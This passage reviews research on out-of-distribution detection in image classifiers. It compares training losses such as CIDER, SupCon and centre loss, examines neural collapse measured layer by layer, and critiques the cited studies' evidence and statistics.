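Comparing CIDER with SupCon is fairer than comparing it with cross-entropy, because the cross-entropy networks trained for 200 epochs and the others for 500. With nearest neighbours, CIDER lowered FPR95 by 13 points, far more than the standard deviation of 2 points over three CIDER runs. The AUROC gain of 0.015 is less certain, because the standard deviation was 0.010. About half of the improvement in FPR95 came from LSUN, where FPR95 fell from 49.0% to 16.2%. On Places365, FPR95 hardly changed and AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.734.

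CIDER also outperformed SupCon in a later test. In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li and Zhang (2025) fine-tuned pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 for 20 epochs. Using nearest neighbours on five mostly similar OOD datasets, they found an average FPR95 of 61.3% with SupCon and 49.6% with CIDER. But the pretrained network without either loss had an FPR95 of 57.0%, and its AUROC of 0.810 differed from CIDER's 0.818 by no more than the variation between runs.

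### Separating the two losses

Ming and colleagues also trained with each loss alone. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, average AUROC over the five OOD datasets, and AUROC on three of those datasets individually.

| Losses | Accuracy | Average | LSUN | SVHN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | 75.2% | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.913 | 0.796 |
| Dispersion | 2.0% | 0.541 | 0.698 | 0.465 | 0.548 |
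| Both | 75.4% | 0.877 | 0.963 | 0.952 | 0.734 |

The dispersion loss is almost useless alone, because it spreads the prototypes apart without requiring any image to be near the prototype of its class. Adding it to the compactness loss raised average AUROC by 0.02 and barely changed accuracy. Ming and colleagues conclude that dispersion is the key to good detection. The experiment is evidence that extra dispersion helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of compactness, because the compactness loss also pushes classes apart.

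The true gain may be larger than 0.02. The compactness-only AUROC on Places365 is 79.63%, exactly the same as CIDER's FPR95 on that dataset in the main results, so one of the two figures could be a copying error. On the other four datasets, adding the dispersion loss raised average AUROC from 0.872 to 0.912.

Angles measured on CIFAR-10 also point to dispersion. The average image was about as far from its class mean with SupCon (22.1°) as with CIDER (21.4°), but the angle between class means was 75.5° with SupCon and 87.5° with CIDER. ID-OOD separability rose from 29.9° to 42.5°. Yet detection on CIFAR-10 hardly improved. With the Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 fell from 14.6% to 13.0% and AUROC stayed at about 0.97. Ming and colleagues found the large improvement in detection on a different dataset from the one on which they measured these angles.

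Li and Zhang measured the same angles for more methods. PALM gives each class several prototypes, while NPOS and Li and Zhang's own HamOS also train on artificial outliers. The angles between class means are too large for CIFAR-100, since a hundred class means can't average much more than 90° apart, so they must come from CIFAR-10. The table therefore lists them beside the CIFAR-10 detection results.

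| Method | Image to own class mean | Between class means | Separability | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon, Mahalanobis | 15.9° | 53.7° | 20.6° | 18.5% |
| CIDER | 34.7° | 95.5° | 59.0° | 16.3% |
| PALM | 40.9° | 93.7° | 53.1° | 32.3% |
| NPOS | 31.9° | 90.6° | 70.5° | 14.4% |
| HamOS | 34.7° | 86.5° | 78.7° | 10.5% |

SupCon had by far the tightest clusters, even relative to the distance between them, but by far the lowest separability. Dispersion is not a reliable guide to detection either, since HamOS detected OOD inputs best but had less dispersion than CIDER, NPOS or PALM. Even higher separability did not always mean better detection. PALM's separability was more than twice SupCon's, but PALM accepted nearly twice as many OOD images as SupCon did. Li and Zhang reasonably conclude that compactness and dispersion are not straightforward measures of how well a network separates ID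 from OOD inputs.

### Centre loss

Centre loss penalises the squared distance between each feature vector and a learned centre for its class:

$$L_{\text{centre}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert f(x_i) - c_{y_i} \rVert^2.$$

Nothing in this formula keeps classes apart. Minimised alone, it would put all inputs at one point, and only the accompanying cross-entropy loss prevents this. Centre loss can also fall without changing the angles between features. Halving every feature vector and every centre cuts the loss to a quarter, and doubling the last layer's weights then keeps the predictions unchanged.

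Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 twice, once with cross-entropy alone and once with 0.01 times the centre loss added. Ray combined features from an early stage of the network, which responds more to texture, with features from the last stage. After training, Ray rescaled the combined features to length one and computed the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance.

A small extra network, the calibration head, computes the final score from this distance, the cosine similarity to the nearest class mean, and the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Ray trained the head on CIFAR-10 images, 5,000 house numbers from SVHN, and images of random noise, then tested the system on other house numbers, more noise, and 50 CIFAR-100 classes chosen to differ from those of CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC for the OOD data.

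| | Without centre loss, one run | With it, same seed | With it, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.1% | 93.4% | 93.4% ± 0.1 |
| House numbers | 0.9372 | 0.9163 | 0.9233 ± 0.0134 |
| CIFAR-100 classes | 0.9079 | 0.8955 | 0.8930 ± 0.0039 |
| Noise | 1.0000 | 0.9980 | 0.9848 ± 0.0213 |
| Average | 0.9483 | 0.9366 | 0.9337 ± 0.0085 |

Ray calls the fall in the average from 0.9483 to 0.9366 significant, but trained the version without centre loss only once. If both versions vary equally from run to run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012, as large as the reported gap. The best of the five runs with centre loss reached 0.9448.

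The CIFAR-100 result is better evidence. The run without centre loss scored almost four standard deviations above the mean of the five runs with it, and the calibration head had not been trained on CIFAR-100 images. Centre loss may well somewhat harm detection of new classes, although a few more runs without it would test this much better.

The house numbers in the head's training data probably had little effect on the result. When Ray trained the head on noise alone, keeping centre loss, AUROC on house numbers was 0.9222 instead of 0.9163. (Ray's text describes this as a fall to 0.8914, which is the CIFAR-100 figure.) The head still makes the result harder to interpret, because any of its three inputs could have become less informative.

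### Why a tighter cluster might hide an outlier

Ray suggests that centre loss compresses the space between classes, so that an input there is no longer far from the nearest class mean. In the accompanying proof, Ray considers a point halfway between two means and assumes that centre loss has brought the means close together. But Ray also reports that the ratio of between-class to within-class distance rose from 2.5 to 7.5. The halfway point should then be about three times as far from either mean as before, relative to class spread.

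*On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning* (2025), which studies classifiers that learn new classes over time, derives the opposite prediction. Tighter clusters and wider gaps both increase the Mahalanobis distance of OOD inputs if those inputs stay in the same place in feature space. But training can move real OOD inputs too. A network that learns to map every cat to nearly the same point may well map an unfamiliar animal there.

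Ray also suggests that tight clusters make the covariance matrix hard to invert reliably, but a related problem seems more likely. Ray adds a constant of $10^{-5}$ to the variance in every direction. Once centre loss has shrunk the variance in some direction well below that constant, the Mahalanobis distance no longer fully rescales that direction, so a shared feature that could have revealed a new source has little effect on the distance. Repeating the test with a smaller constant would be an easy way to check this.

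### Dispersion, the sphere and the detector

Centre loss differs from CIDER most obviously in having no dispersion term. Ming and colleagues' ablation shows that such a term can help, but neither study tried adding one to centre loss. A lack of dispersion also fits poorly with Ray's ratio of 7.5, since CIDER's angles on CIFAR-10 give a ratio of only about 4, although the two ratios may be defined differently.

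Another difference is that CIDER trains with features on the sphere, whereas Ray moves them there after training. Neither study changed only this factor, but Ray cites 2022 work by Haas, Yolland and Rabus in which rescaling features to length one was associated with earlier neural collapse and better OOD detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) enforces collapse in part of a network to improve detection. Tight clusters are therefore unlikely to be the whole problem.

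The choice of detector has been tested more, though only for CIDER. CIDER beat SupCon on CIFAR-100 with both nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance, while Ray compared the two networks only through the calibration head. This gap matters because a training method that suits one detector may not suit another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks. With near-OOD data left out, the particular pairing of network and detector accounted for a third of the variation in AUROC.

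### CIDER on near-OOD images

The choice of OOD data probably explains more of the apparent conflict. All five of Ming and colleagues' test sets for CIFAR-100 are far-OOD, but clustering by label should help most with new classes of similar images. Zhang and colleagues later tested CIDER on both kinds. The table gives AUROC for cross-entropy training and then for CIDER, both with CIDER's default nearest-neighbour detector.

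| Training data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 → 0.907 | 0.930 → 0.947 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.802 → 0.731 | 0.824 → 0.805 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.816 → 0.806 | 0.932 → 0.907 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.711 → 0.690 | 0.902 → 0.922 |

The 0.802 comes from *OODD* (2025), which used the same benchmark. CIDER did not clearly improve near-OOD detection on any of the four datasets, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered AUROC by 0.07, many times the variation between runs. Even the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier had a higher AUROC there, 0.803.

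The far-OOD result for CIFAR-100 also differs from the large improvement that Ming and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller network, and their far-OOD group includes neither LSUN nor iSUN. On the three datasets that both groups used, CIDER's average AUROC in Ming and colleagues' results is only 0.001 higher than SupCon's, because CIDER does worse on Places365, which cancels its gains on SVHN and Textures.

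The drop in near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 may come from OOD classes whose features fall inside training clusters. For example, CIFAR-100 has a class of pickup trucks, and the OOD images include trucks from CIFAR-10. Moving the pickup cluster further from the other 99 does not separate it from those trucks. Counting the OOD images that fall within the radius of a training cluster, with and without the dispersion loss, would test this explanation.

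On CIFAR-10, CIDER made essentially no difference to the detection of new classes (near-OOD detection), and centre loss lowered AUROC by only about 0.01.

### Other experiments with compactness

The most careful comparison involving a centre term comes from Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. They trained ResNet-18 networks five times with cross-entropy and five times with a prototype loss,

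$$L = L_{\text{DCE}} + \lambda L_{\text{centre}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{DCE}}$ is cross-entropy in which each logit is the negative squared distance to a class prototype, multiplied by a constant. The features are not confined to a sphere. The table gives results for cross-entropy first, then for the prototype loss.

| Training data | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% → 95.1% | 0.882 → 0.879 | 0.910 → 0.913 |
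| CIFAR-100 | 77.1% → 78.2% | 0.809 → 0.800 | 0.805 → 0.799 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 86.7% → 86.1% | 0.835 → 0.808 | 0.912 → 0.897 |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose but near-OOD detection got worse, as in Ray's experiment. On ImageNet, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten times the standard deviation between runs, too large a drop to attribute to chance.

Centre loss may still not be the cause. Genç and colleagues also replaced ordinary logits with distances, and they set $\lambda$ to only 0.001 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On those two datasets, they scored the cross-entropy networks by the entropy of their predictions but the prototype networks by MSP. They note that their results apply to pairings of a loss with a score rather than to the loss alone. They did not measure how tight the clusters became.

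Other recent methods assume that a single tight cluster is too simple a target for a varied class. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, split a prototype when the images around it are too spread out, and remove prototypes that lie too close to another class. Fixing the number of prototypes can also cause prototypes from different classes to practically merge. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained PALM with six prototypes per class on CIFAR-100 and found 55 such pairs, in classes as similar as leopard and tiger. These methods change the number of clusters along with their tightness, so they don't isolate the effect of compactness either.

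A direct test would be to train the same network with centre loss, with a dispersion loss, with both, and with neither, several times each. Scoring all four versions on near-OOD and far-OOD images, using both nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance, would distinguish between most of the remaining explanations.

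## Neural collapse measured layer by layer

Neural collapse is the extreme case of clustering by class label. Within one network, the layers with the most collapse tend to detect OOD inputs best. But those layers are also deeper in the network, so their better detection may be partly due to depth. At a fixed depth, more collapse has not reliably meant better detection.

### Four properties and a simplex

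Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, gave the phenomenon its name. They trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets, and continued long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. Four properties emerged in this late phase:

1. The features of each class shrink towards the class mean.
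2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible, with the same angle between every pair.
3. The last layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
4. The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

The arrangement of the means is called a simplex. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two means is $-1/(C-1)$. Three class means lie in a plane, 120° apart, and every training image sits at its class's mean. Four means form the corners of a tetrahedron. A simplex of $C$ classes needs at least $C-1$ dimensions, so, as *MahaVar* notes, a vision transformer with 768 features cannot fit a full simplex of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

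The usual measure of the first property compares the covariance within classes, $\Sigma$, with the covariance of the class means, $B$:

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{trace}\left(\Sigma B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $B^{\dagger}$ inverts $B$ along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero along the others. A lower value means more collapse. In the two-coordinate example, the class coordinate $s$ has a variance of 1 within classes and 9 between them, so NC1 is $1/18$, or about 0.06. The shared coordinate $b$ contributes nothing, however widely it varies. A low NC1 therefore doesn't show that a network has lost its shared features, although complete collapse would require it.

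### An encoder that spreads and a projector that collapses

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) measured NC1 at different layers of VGG17, an image classifier trained on 100 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-100). OOD detection was better at layers with stronger collapse (R = 0.77), but transfer was worse (R = −0.60). Transfer here means how well a new classifier trained on a layer's features can tell apart the classes of an OOD dataset.

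They concluded that one layer can't serve both purposes well and built a network with two parts. The encoder, which does most of the processing, should keep its features spread out. To achieve this, they rescale the features of each training batch to length one and add the loss

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log \min_{i \neq n} \lVert z_n - z_i \rVert.$$

A batch of 512 images contains about five from each class, so an image's nearest neighbour will usually belong to its own class. If the classes shrank to points, these distances would approach zero and the loss would grow without limit. (The loss estimates the entropy of the features, which falls without limit in the same way.)

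After the encoder comes the projector, two layers that should collapse the features. Harun and colleagues set their weights to a simplex and never train them. For a layer with $D$ outputs, the basic form is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{D}{D-1}}\left(I - \tfrac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The network then rescales the projector's output to length one and passes it to an ordinary last layer.

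The table compares the encoder with the projector, in that order. Detection error is the FPR95 of the energy score, and both errors are averages over eight OOD datasets.

| Network | NC1 | Detection error | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.18 → 0.39 | 87.6% → 65.1% | 41.9% → 66.4% |
| VGG17, last layer also fixed | 3.79 → 0.09 | 90.6% → 69.5% | 57.4% → 84.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.76 → 0.34 | 86.2% → 69.7% | 47.7% → 63.1% |
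| ViT-Tiny | 5.77 → 2.75 | 90.9% → 83.2% | 52.6% → 63.5% |

In every network, the projector was more collapsed, detected out-of-distribution inputs better and transferred worse. Fixing the last layer as well made the projector's collapse much stronger, but both detection and transfer got worse.

The gain in detection varied greatly with the OOD data. For the main VGG17, the error fell from 82% to 42% on flowers and from 98% to 48% on CIFAR-100, whose tiny photographs look blurred when enlarged for this network. It fell only from 67% to 61% on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as paintings, toys and other renditions, and stayed at 99% on aircraft.

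Some of these OOD datasets also contain classes the network was trained on. The training set, ImageNet-100, includes almost twenty dog breeds, and the OOD data include a collection of pets and STL-10, which has a dog class. A detector that accepts a photograph of a Chihuahua from the pet collection as in-distribution is arguably correct, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

### Depth and the energy score as other explanations

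The projector computes its features from the encoder's output alone, so they can't contain information about an input that the encoder's output lacks. A detector that applied the projector's two fixed layers to the encoder's features would do exactly as well as one given the projector's features. Collapse in the later layer can therefore help detection only by making existing information easier to use with a particular score.

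The energy score is awkward for comparing layers because it needs logits, which only the last layer produces. Harun and colleagues report a classification error for the encoder (15.5%, against 12.6% for the projector), so they presumably trained a separate classifier on the encoder's features. If so, the encoder's energy score depends on the scale of that classifier's logits. Lee and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which is computed directly from features, and found that earlier layers of a DenseNet often detected OOD inputs better than the last one.

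The energy score also did suspiciously badly on the ordinary networks that Harun and colleagues used for comparison. Its average FPR95 was 94.9% on a plain VGG17 and 97.4% on a plain ResNet-18, while random guessing gives 95%. The plain VGG17 wrongly accepted 93% of NINCO, a set of images hand-checked to contain no ImageNet classes. In another study that used the energy score, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet accepted 61% of them. Label smoothing, which Harun and colleagues used throughout, may be one reason, since it discourages large differences between logits. Whatever the cause, much of the improvement from 94.9% to 65.1% may come from undoing harm that their training did to the score.

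Later layers are more collapsed, but they are also closer to the labels and their features have been through more processing, and any of these differences could produce the correlation. The correlation is also little guide to the size of the effect, because Harun and colleagues rescaled the errors so that each OOD dataset's best layer gets 0 and its worst gets 1. A dataset on which the error falls by one point then counts as much as one on which it halves.

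Comparing versions of the same layer avoids the problem of depth. The paper reports NC1 and detection error for ten versions of the VGG17 projector, with changes to its depth, width, loss or normalisation. The correlation between NC1 and detection error is only about 0.07, or 0.19 without the one-layer version, which did far worse than the rest. In some individual comparisons, more collapse did come with lower error. Fixing the projector's weights instead of training them lowered NC1 from 0.50 to 0.39 and the error from 74.0% to 65.1%. But removing the entropy term lowered NC1 to 0.26 and raised the error to 67.5%.

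The one-layer projector shows that NC1 can improve greatly while detection stays the same. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the simplex matrix only subtracts the average of the 512 numbers and multiplies what is left by 1.001. A rotated version of the matrix would preserve distances just as well. Such a layer can hardly collapse anything, and its detection error of 87.4% was no better than the 86.6% of the encoder before it. Yet NC1 fell from 1.67 to 0.38, nearly the value of the successful two-layer projector. The rescaling to length one, or a difference in how the researchers pooled the encoder's features, must account for most of that fall.

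ViT-Tiny showed the reverse. Its projector had a slightly higher NC1 than the last features of the plain network (2.75 against 2.47) but a lower detection error (83.2% against 90.2%).

Applying nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance to every layer would show whether the pattern holds for detectors that don't use logits. The experiments are good evidence that this two-layer projector improves detection with the energy score, but weak evidence that collapse is the reason.

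### Using the classifier's weights as a map

If training has gone some way towards collapse, a detector can find the clusters without storing any training features. The features of a class gather at its mean, and the mean points the same way as the class's weight vector. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, combine these two properties to show that for a training input with features $h$ and predicted class $c$, full collapse gives

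$$h - \mu_0 \to \lambda\, w_c,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the overall mean and $\lambda$ a positive number. Subtracting $\mu_0$ removes the component that all the features share, which would otherwise hide the alignment.

Their detector scores an input by how closely it follows this pattern, and adds the size of its features:

$$S(x) = \cos(w_c,\, h - \mu_0)\,\lVert w_c \rVert + \alpha \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

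The first term accepts a cone of directions around each weight vector. The second rejects inputs whose features lie near the origin. Liu and Qin reason that training pushes the features of familiar inputs outwards to form the simplex, but does not optimise the network to do the same with unfamiliar ones. They choose $\alpha$ from four values by testing the detector on images of random noise.

The table gives average AUROC for networks others had trained in the ordinary way. The Scale detector rescales the features before computing the energy.

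| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.898 | 0.816 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.826 |
| Scale | 0.860 | 0.903 |
| Liu and Qin, direction only | 0.905 | 0.844 |
| Liu and Qin, direction and size | 0.905 | 0.886 |

Liu and Qin's detector does well on both datasets, though it is not the best on either. Nearest neighbours and Scale each do well on only one. Their detector is also about as fast as the softmax baseline. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours took almost four times as long per image.

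Neither network had fully collapsed, so the detector needs only partial collapse. When the clusters are loose, as on ImageNet, the magnitude of the features makes up for much of the weak clustering. Adding magnitude to a nearest-neighbour detector, which otherwise ignores it, also raised AUROC on ImageNet from 0.824 to 0.864. Magnitude did not help on CIFAR-10, where the clusters are tighter.

The derivation covers only training inputs, and the claim about OOD inputs is a hypothesis that Liu and Qin tested on examples. An unfamiliar truck whose features fall in the middle of the pickup cluster would still pass the direction test.

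### An early experiment that collapsed networks on purpose

*Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2022) came closer to testing cause and effect. Later papers on opposing sides cite it, though its results fully support neither side. *NECO*, another detector based on collapse, cites it as a demonstration that collapsed models detect out-of-distribution inputs better. Ray cites it while arguing against collapsing features.

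Most of the paper concerns rescaling features to length one during training. With this change, a ResNet-18 collapsed sooner, and after 60 epochs its average AUROC exceeded that of the benchmark the paper built on, which used 350 epochs. The worst of several runs improved by 0.047. Collapse and better detection occurred together, but the rescaling could have caused each independently.

Haas and colleagues also tracked fifteen ResNet-18 networks without rescaling. Collapse and AUROC were correlated over the whole of training, as expected when both increase with training, but the correlation disappeared between epochs 150 and 350.

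Haas and colleagues then took all fifteen networks at epoch 50 and trained two copies of each for another 20 epochs. One copy continued with cross-entropy, while the other minimised only measures of collapse. After two epochs, AUROC had risen by an average of 0.038 in the collapsing copies and 0.008 in the cross-entropy copies, which never gained more than 0.017 on average. But after five epochs, AUROC was past its peak in nearly all of the collapsing copies. They write that "more NC is not always better", and found no amount of collapse that directly predicted AUROC.

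This is better evidence than a comparison between layers, because both groups have the same architecture, depth and starting weights. It suggests that moderate collapse helps but further collapse can undo some of that gain. It doesn't isolate the effect of compactness, since the measures of collapse also reward wide and equal angles between classes, much as CIDER's dispersion loss does. The two groups also differ in whether they kept cross-entropy. Adding the collapse measures to cross-entropy, instead of replacing it, would remove that difference.

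In a later paper, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023), the same researchers describe the connection to collapse in their earlier work as unclear. They also argue that collapse destroys a useful signal, the length of the feature vector. Full collapse makes all class means equally long, so length can no longer indicate how familiar an input is.

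Rescaling during training avoids this, because the loss then depends only on direction. Each update moves a feature vector at a right angle to itself, which makes it longer. For example, a vector of length 3 that moves by 1 then has a length of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. Vectors that receive many updates therefore grow long. Haas and colleagues suggest that inputs with common features benefit most from these updates, which would make length a measure of familiarity. With the length before rescaling as the only score, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs had an AUROC of 0.974 on house numbers and 0.887 on CIFAR-100.

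This account conflicts with Liu and Qin's, in which collapse causes familiar inputs to have long feature vectors. Liu and Qin's results fit Haas and colleagues' argument slightly better, because length helped detection on ImageNet, where collapse was weaker, but not on CIFAR-10. However, the two networks also differ in size, training data and number of classes.

### Does collapse hide simple shifts?

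*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that collapse makes detectors miss images that are simple but clearly unlike the training data, such as handwritten digits. Collapse concentrates feature variance in the few directions that separate the classes, and those directions then dominate ordinary distances. In a WideResNet image classifier, the main directions held 28 times as much variance as all the others together on CIFAR-10, and 490 times on CIFAR-100.

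Suppose the squared distance between two familiar inputs is typically 490 in the main directions and 1 in the remaining ones. An OOD input with ten times the usual squared distance in the remaining directions has a total of 500 instead of 491. Ordinary variation would easily hide this 2% increase.

The proposed remedy, D-KNN, splits the length-normalised features into the main directions and the rest, and computes a nearest-neighbour distance in each part. It then standardises and averages the two distances, as the combined score for text models does. The table gives FPR95 for the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

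| Detector | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Average, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.01% | 87.2% | 50.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 100.0% | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 31.3% | 42.1% | 36.8% |
| D-KNN | 2.3% | 32.0% | 26.7% |

D-KNN clearly improves on nearest neighbours here, and the arithmetic behind it is sound. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results on house numbers also support rescaling low-variance directions. The evidence that neural collapse makes detectors especially likely to miss simple images is much weaker.

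Nearest neighbours did better on handwritten digits than on house numbers, textures or two of the three sets of scenes, so the digits were not unusually hard for this network. A ResNet-18 did have unusual difficulty with them, with an FPR95 of 83.5% compared with 54.8% on house numbers. But Peng and colleagues' explanation requires the ResNet-18 to be closer to full collapse than the larger networks, and they regard it as further away.

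The Mahalanobis distance accepted every digit as in-distribution, even though it also rescales the neglected directions and so should have detected differences along them. A more likely cause than the neglect of those directions is short feature vectors, which Müller and Hein blame for similar failures on plain images. D-KNN first rescales every vector to length one, which may explain some of its advantage over the Mahalanobis distance.

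Results from training with the supervised contrastive loss suggest that collapse does not stop nearest neighbours from detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Peng and colleagues say that this loss often causes more severe collapse than cross-entropy. Yet on CIFAR-10, the FPR95 of nearest neighbours fell from 24.2% to 6.5% on handwritten digits, and from 30.3% to 10.9% on average over the seven datasets.

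Peng and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100 photographs with added noise of the kind a camera fault might produce. Their abstract reports an increase in AUROC from 0.797 to 0.949, but 0.797 is the score for the maximum softmax probability, and nearest neighbours already reached 0.934. The equal weighting also worsened detection on some datasets. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, D-KNN raised FPR95 on handwritten digits from 1.6% to 5.5%, and on ImageNet it raised FPR95 on ImageNet-O from 64.9% to 74.5%.

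Their theorem states that the detection error vanishes as collapse becomes complete. It assumes that the gap $\Delta$ between the average distances of OOD and ID inputs stays fixed while the spread $\sigma$ of the ID distances shrinks to zero. The share of ID inputs wrongly flagged is then at most

$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

But a network that shrinks a feature for in-distribution inputs may also shrink it for out-of-distribution inputs. If $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ both halve, the bound stays the same.

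### Where the OOD features go

Whether a detector can still identify OOD inputs after collapse therefore depends on where the network places their features. *NECO* reports that these features drift towards directions perpendicular to the class means as training continues, which would make OOD inputs easy to detect. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found less separation. They plotted features of images from two CIFAR-10 classes alongside features of house-number images. Even after outlier exposure, the house-number features lay almost entirely in the same subspace as the CIFAR-10 features.

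Wu and colleagues therefore train the network to use the empty directions. For each image in an extra collection of outliers, with features $z$ rescaled to length one, they add the loss

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c |z^\top w_c|,$$

where the weight vectors $w_c$ also have length one. The loss is zero when the outlier's features are perpendicular to every class. Another term pulls each familiar image towards its class's weight vector, and adding it improved detection further. On CIFAR-100, the full method had an average FPR95 of 29.6%, about eight points below outlier exposure alone. In this design, tight clusters help because the training also tells the network where to put everything else. It needs examples of outliers to do so, and new classes that resemble neither those outliers nor one another may still land among the familiar ones.

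## Cluster geometry compared across pretrained vision models

Comparing the last-layer features of many trained networks avoids the problem of depth, since the features all come from the same layer. Janiak and colleagues compared 22 pretrained vision transformers this way and found that the product of two geometric measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85 in absolute value with the performance of Mahalanobis detectors. The correlation can't show that tight class clusters cause good detection, because neither measure exactly captures how tight the clusters are, and the networks also differ in training data, objective and size.

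### The same detector on different networks

The ID data were the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The OOD data were two near-OOD datasets (NINCO and SSB-Hard) and three far-OOD datasets (iNaturalist, OpenImages-O and Textures). For each network, Janiak and colleagues computed the class distance and the relative distance, which is the class distance minus the distance to a single Gaussian for all the data. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the five OOD datasets for six of the networks. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

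| Network | Training | Class distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet-21k labels | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| ViT | The same, then the 1,000 ID classes | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| EVA02 | Filling in masked images | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| EVA02 | The same, then ImageNet-21k labels | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| EVA02 | Filling in masked images, then the 1,000 ID classes | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| DINOv2 | No class labels | 33.8% | 41.4% |

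Fine-tuning on the ID classes lowered FPR95 by 17.5 points for ViT and 15.8 for EVA02 with the class distance, but by only 2.2 and 3.7 with the relative distance. Changing the detector could therefore achieve much of what fine-tuning did for the class distance. The fine-tuned EVA02 also takes larger images, which may account for some of its improvement. DINOv2 had never trained on class labels, yet with the class distance it did better than all but three of the other networks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that features must cluster by label.

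Accuracy was also a poor predictor of how well a model detected out-of-distribution inputs. A ViT with 78.5% accuracy on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 35.7%, while a network called MAE had 83.5% accuracy but a worse FPR95 of 43.5%.

### Local dimension and spectral slope

To explain these differences, Janiak and colleagues computed more than a dozen measures of each network's ID features and correlated them with FPR95. FPR95 for the relative distance correlated most strongly with measures of within-class spread. For the pooled distance, which ignores labels, it correlated mainly with the overall covariance and the spread of the class means. Results for the class distance fell in between. This roughly matches the formulas, since the pooled distance uses only the overall mean and covariance.

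Two of the measures turned out to matter most in combination. Local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by $2^m$ in $m$ dimensions. With $r_j(z)$ for the distance from $z$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

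$$m(z) = \frac{k}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\big(r_k(z)/r_j(z)\big)}.$$

Fifty neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3, ..., 50, as on a line, give $m(z) = 1.06$. Janiak and colleagues used $k = 50$ and averaged $m(z)$ over the dataset to get a single value $m$.

The spectral slope describes how unevenly the spread within classes is divided among directions. Let $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ be the variances of the within-class covariance $\Sigma$ along its principal directions. The slope $s$ is that of the straight line that best fits their logarithms:

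$$\log \lambda_i \approx a + s\,i.$$

A slope of $-0.005$ means each variance is about 0.5% smaller than the one before. Over 768 directions, the largest variance is then about 46 times the smallest.

Janiak and colleagues report that the product $m|s|$ tracked detection performance across networks and all three distances, although neither measure alone was enough to explain it.

### Which way the relation runs

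Janiak and colleagues describe the product as a trade-off. They take a steep slope as a sign of compact classes, because most of the variation within a class then lies in a few directions. They argue that detection needs very compact classes where the local dimension is low, but can work with looser classes where it is high, because OOD inputs can then deviate in many directions.

Janiak and colleagues state in their conference slides that a lower $m|s|$ goes with a lower FPR95, which means better detection. (The correlation in the slides is negative, $-0.85$, because the plots enter the slope as a negative number.) So among networks with the same local dimension, those with the steeper slope, and by this reading the more compact classes, tended to detect OOD inputs worse. If a high dimension and a steep slope each helped, as the trade-off implies, detection should instead be best where both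 are large. The trade-off may describe which combinations of dimension and slope occur in good networks, but it doesn't explain why a small product should be good.

The slope is also a strange measure of compactness. If every class shrank to half its size around its own mean, all the variances would fall to a quarter and their logarithms would drop by the same amount. The slope, and so $|s|$, would stay the same even though the classes would be twice as tight relative to the distances between their means.

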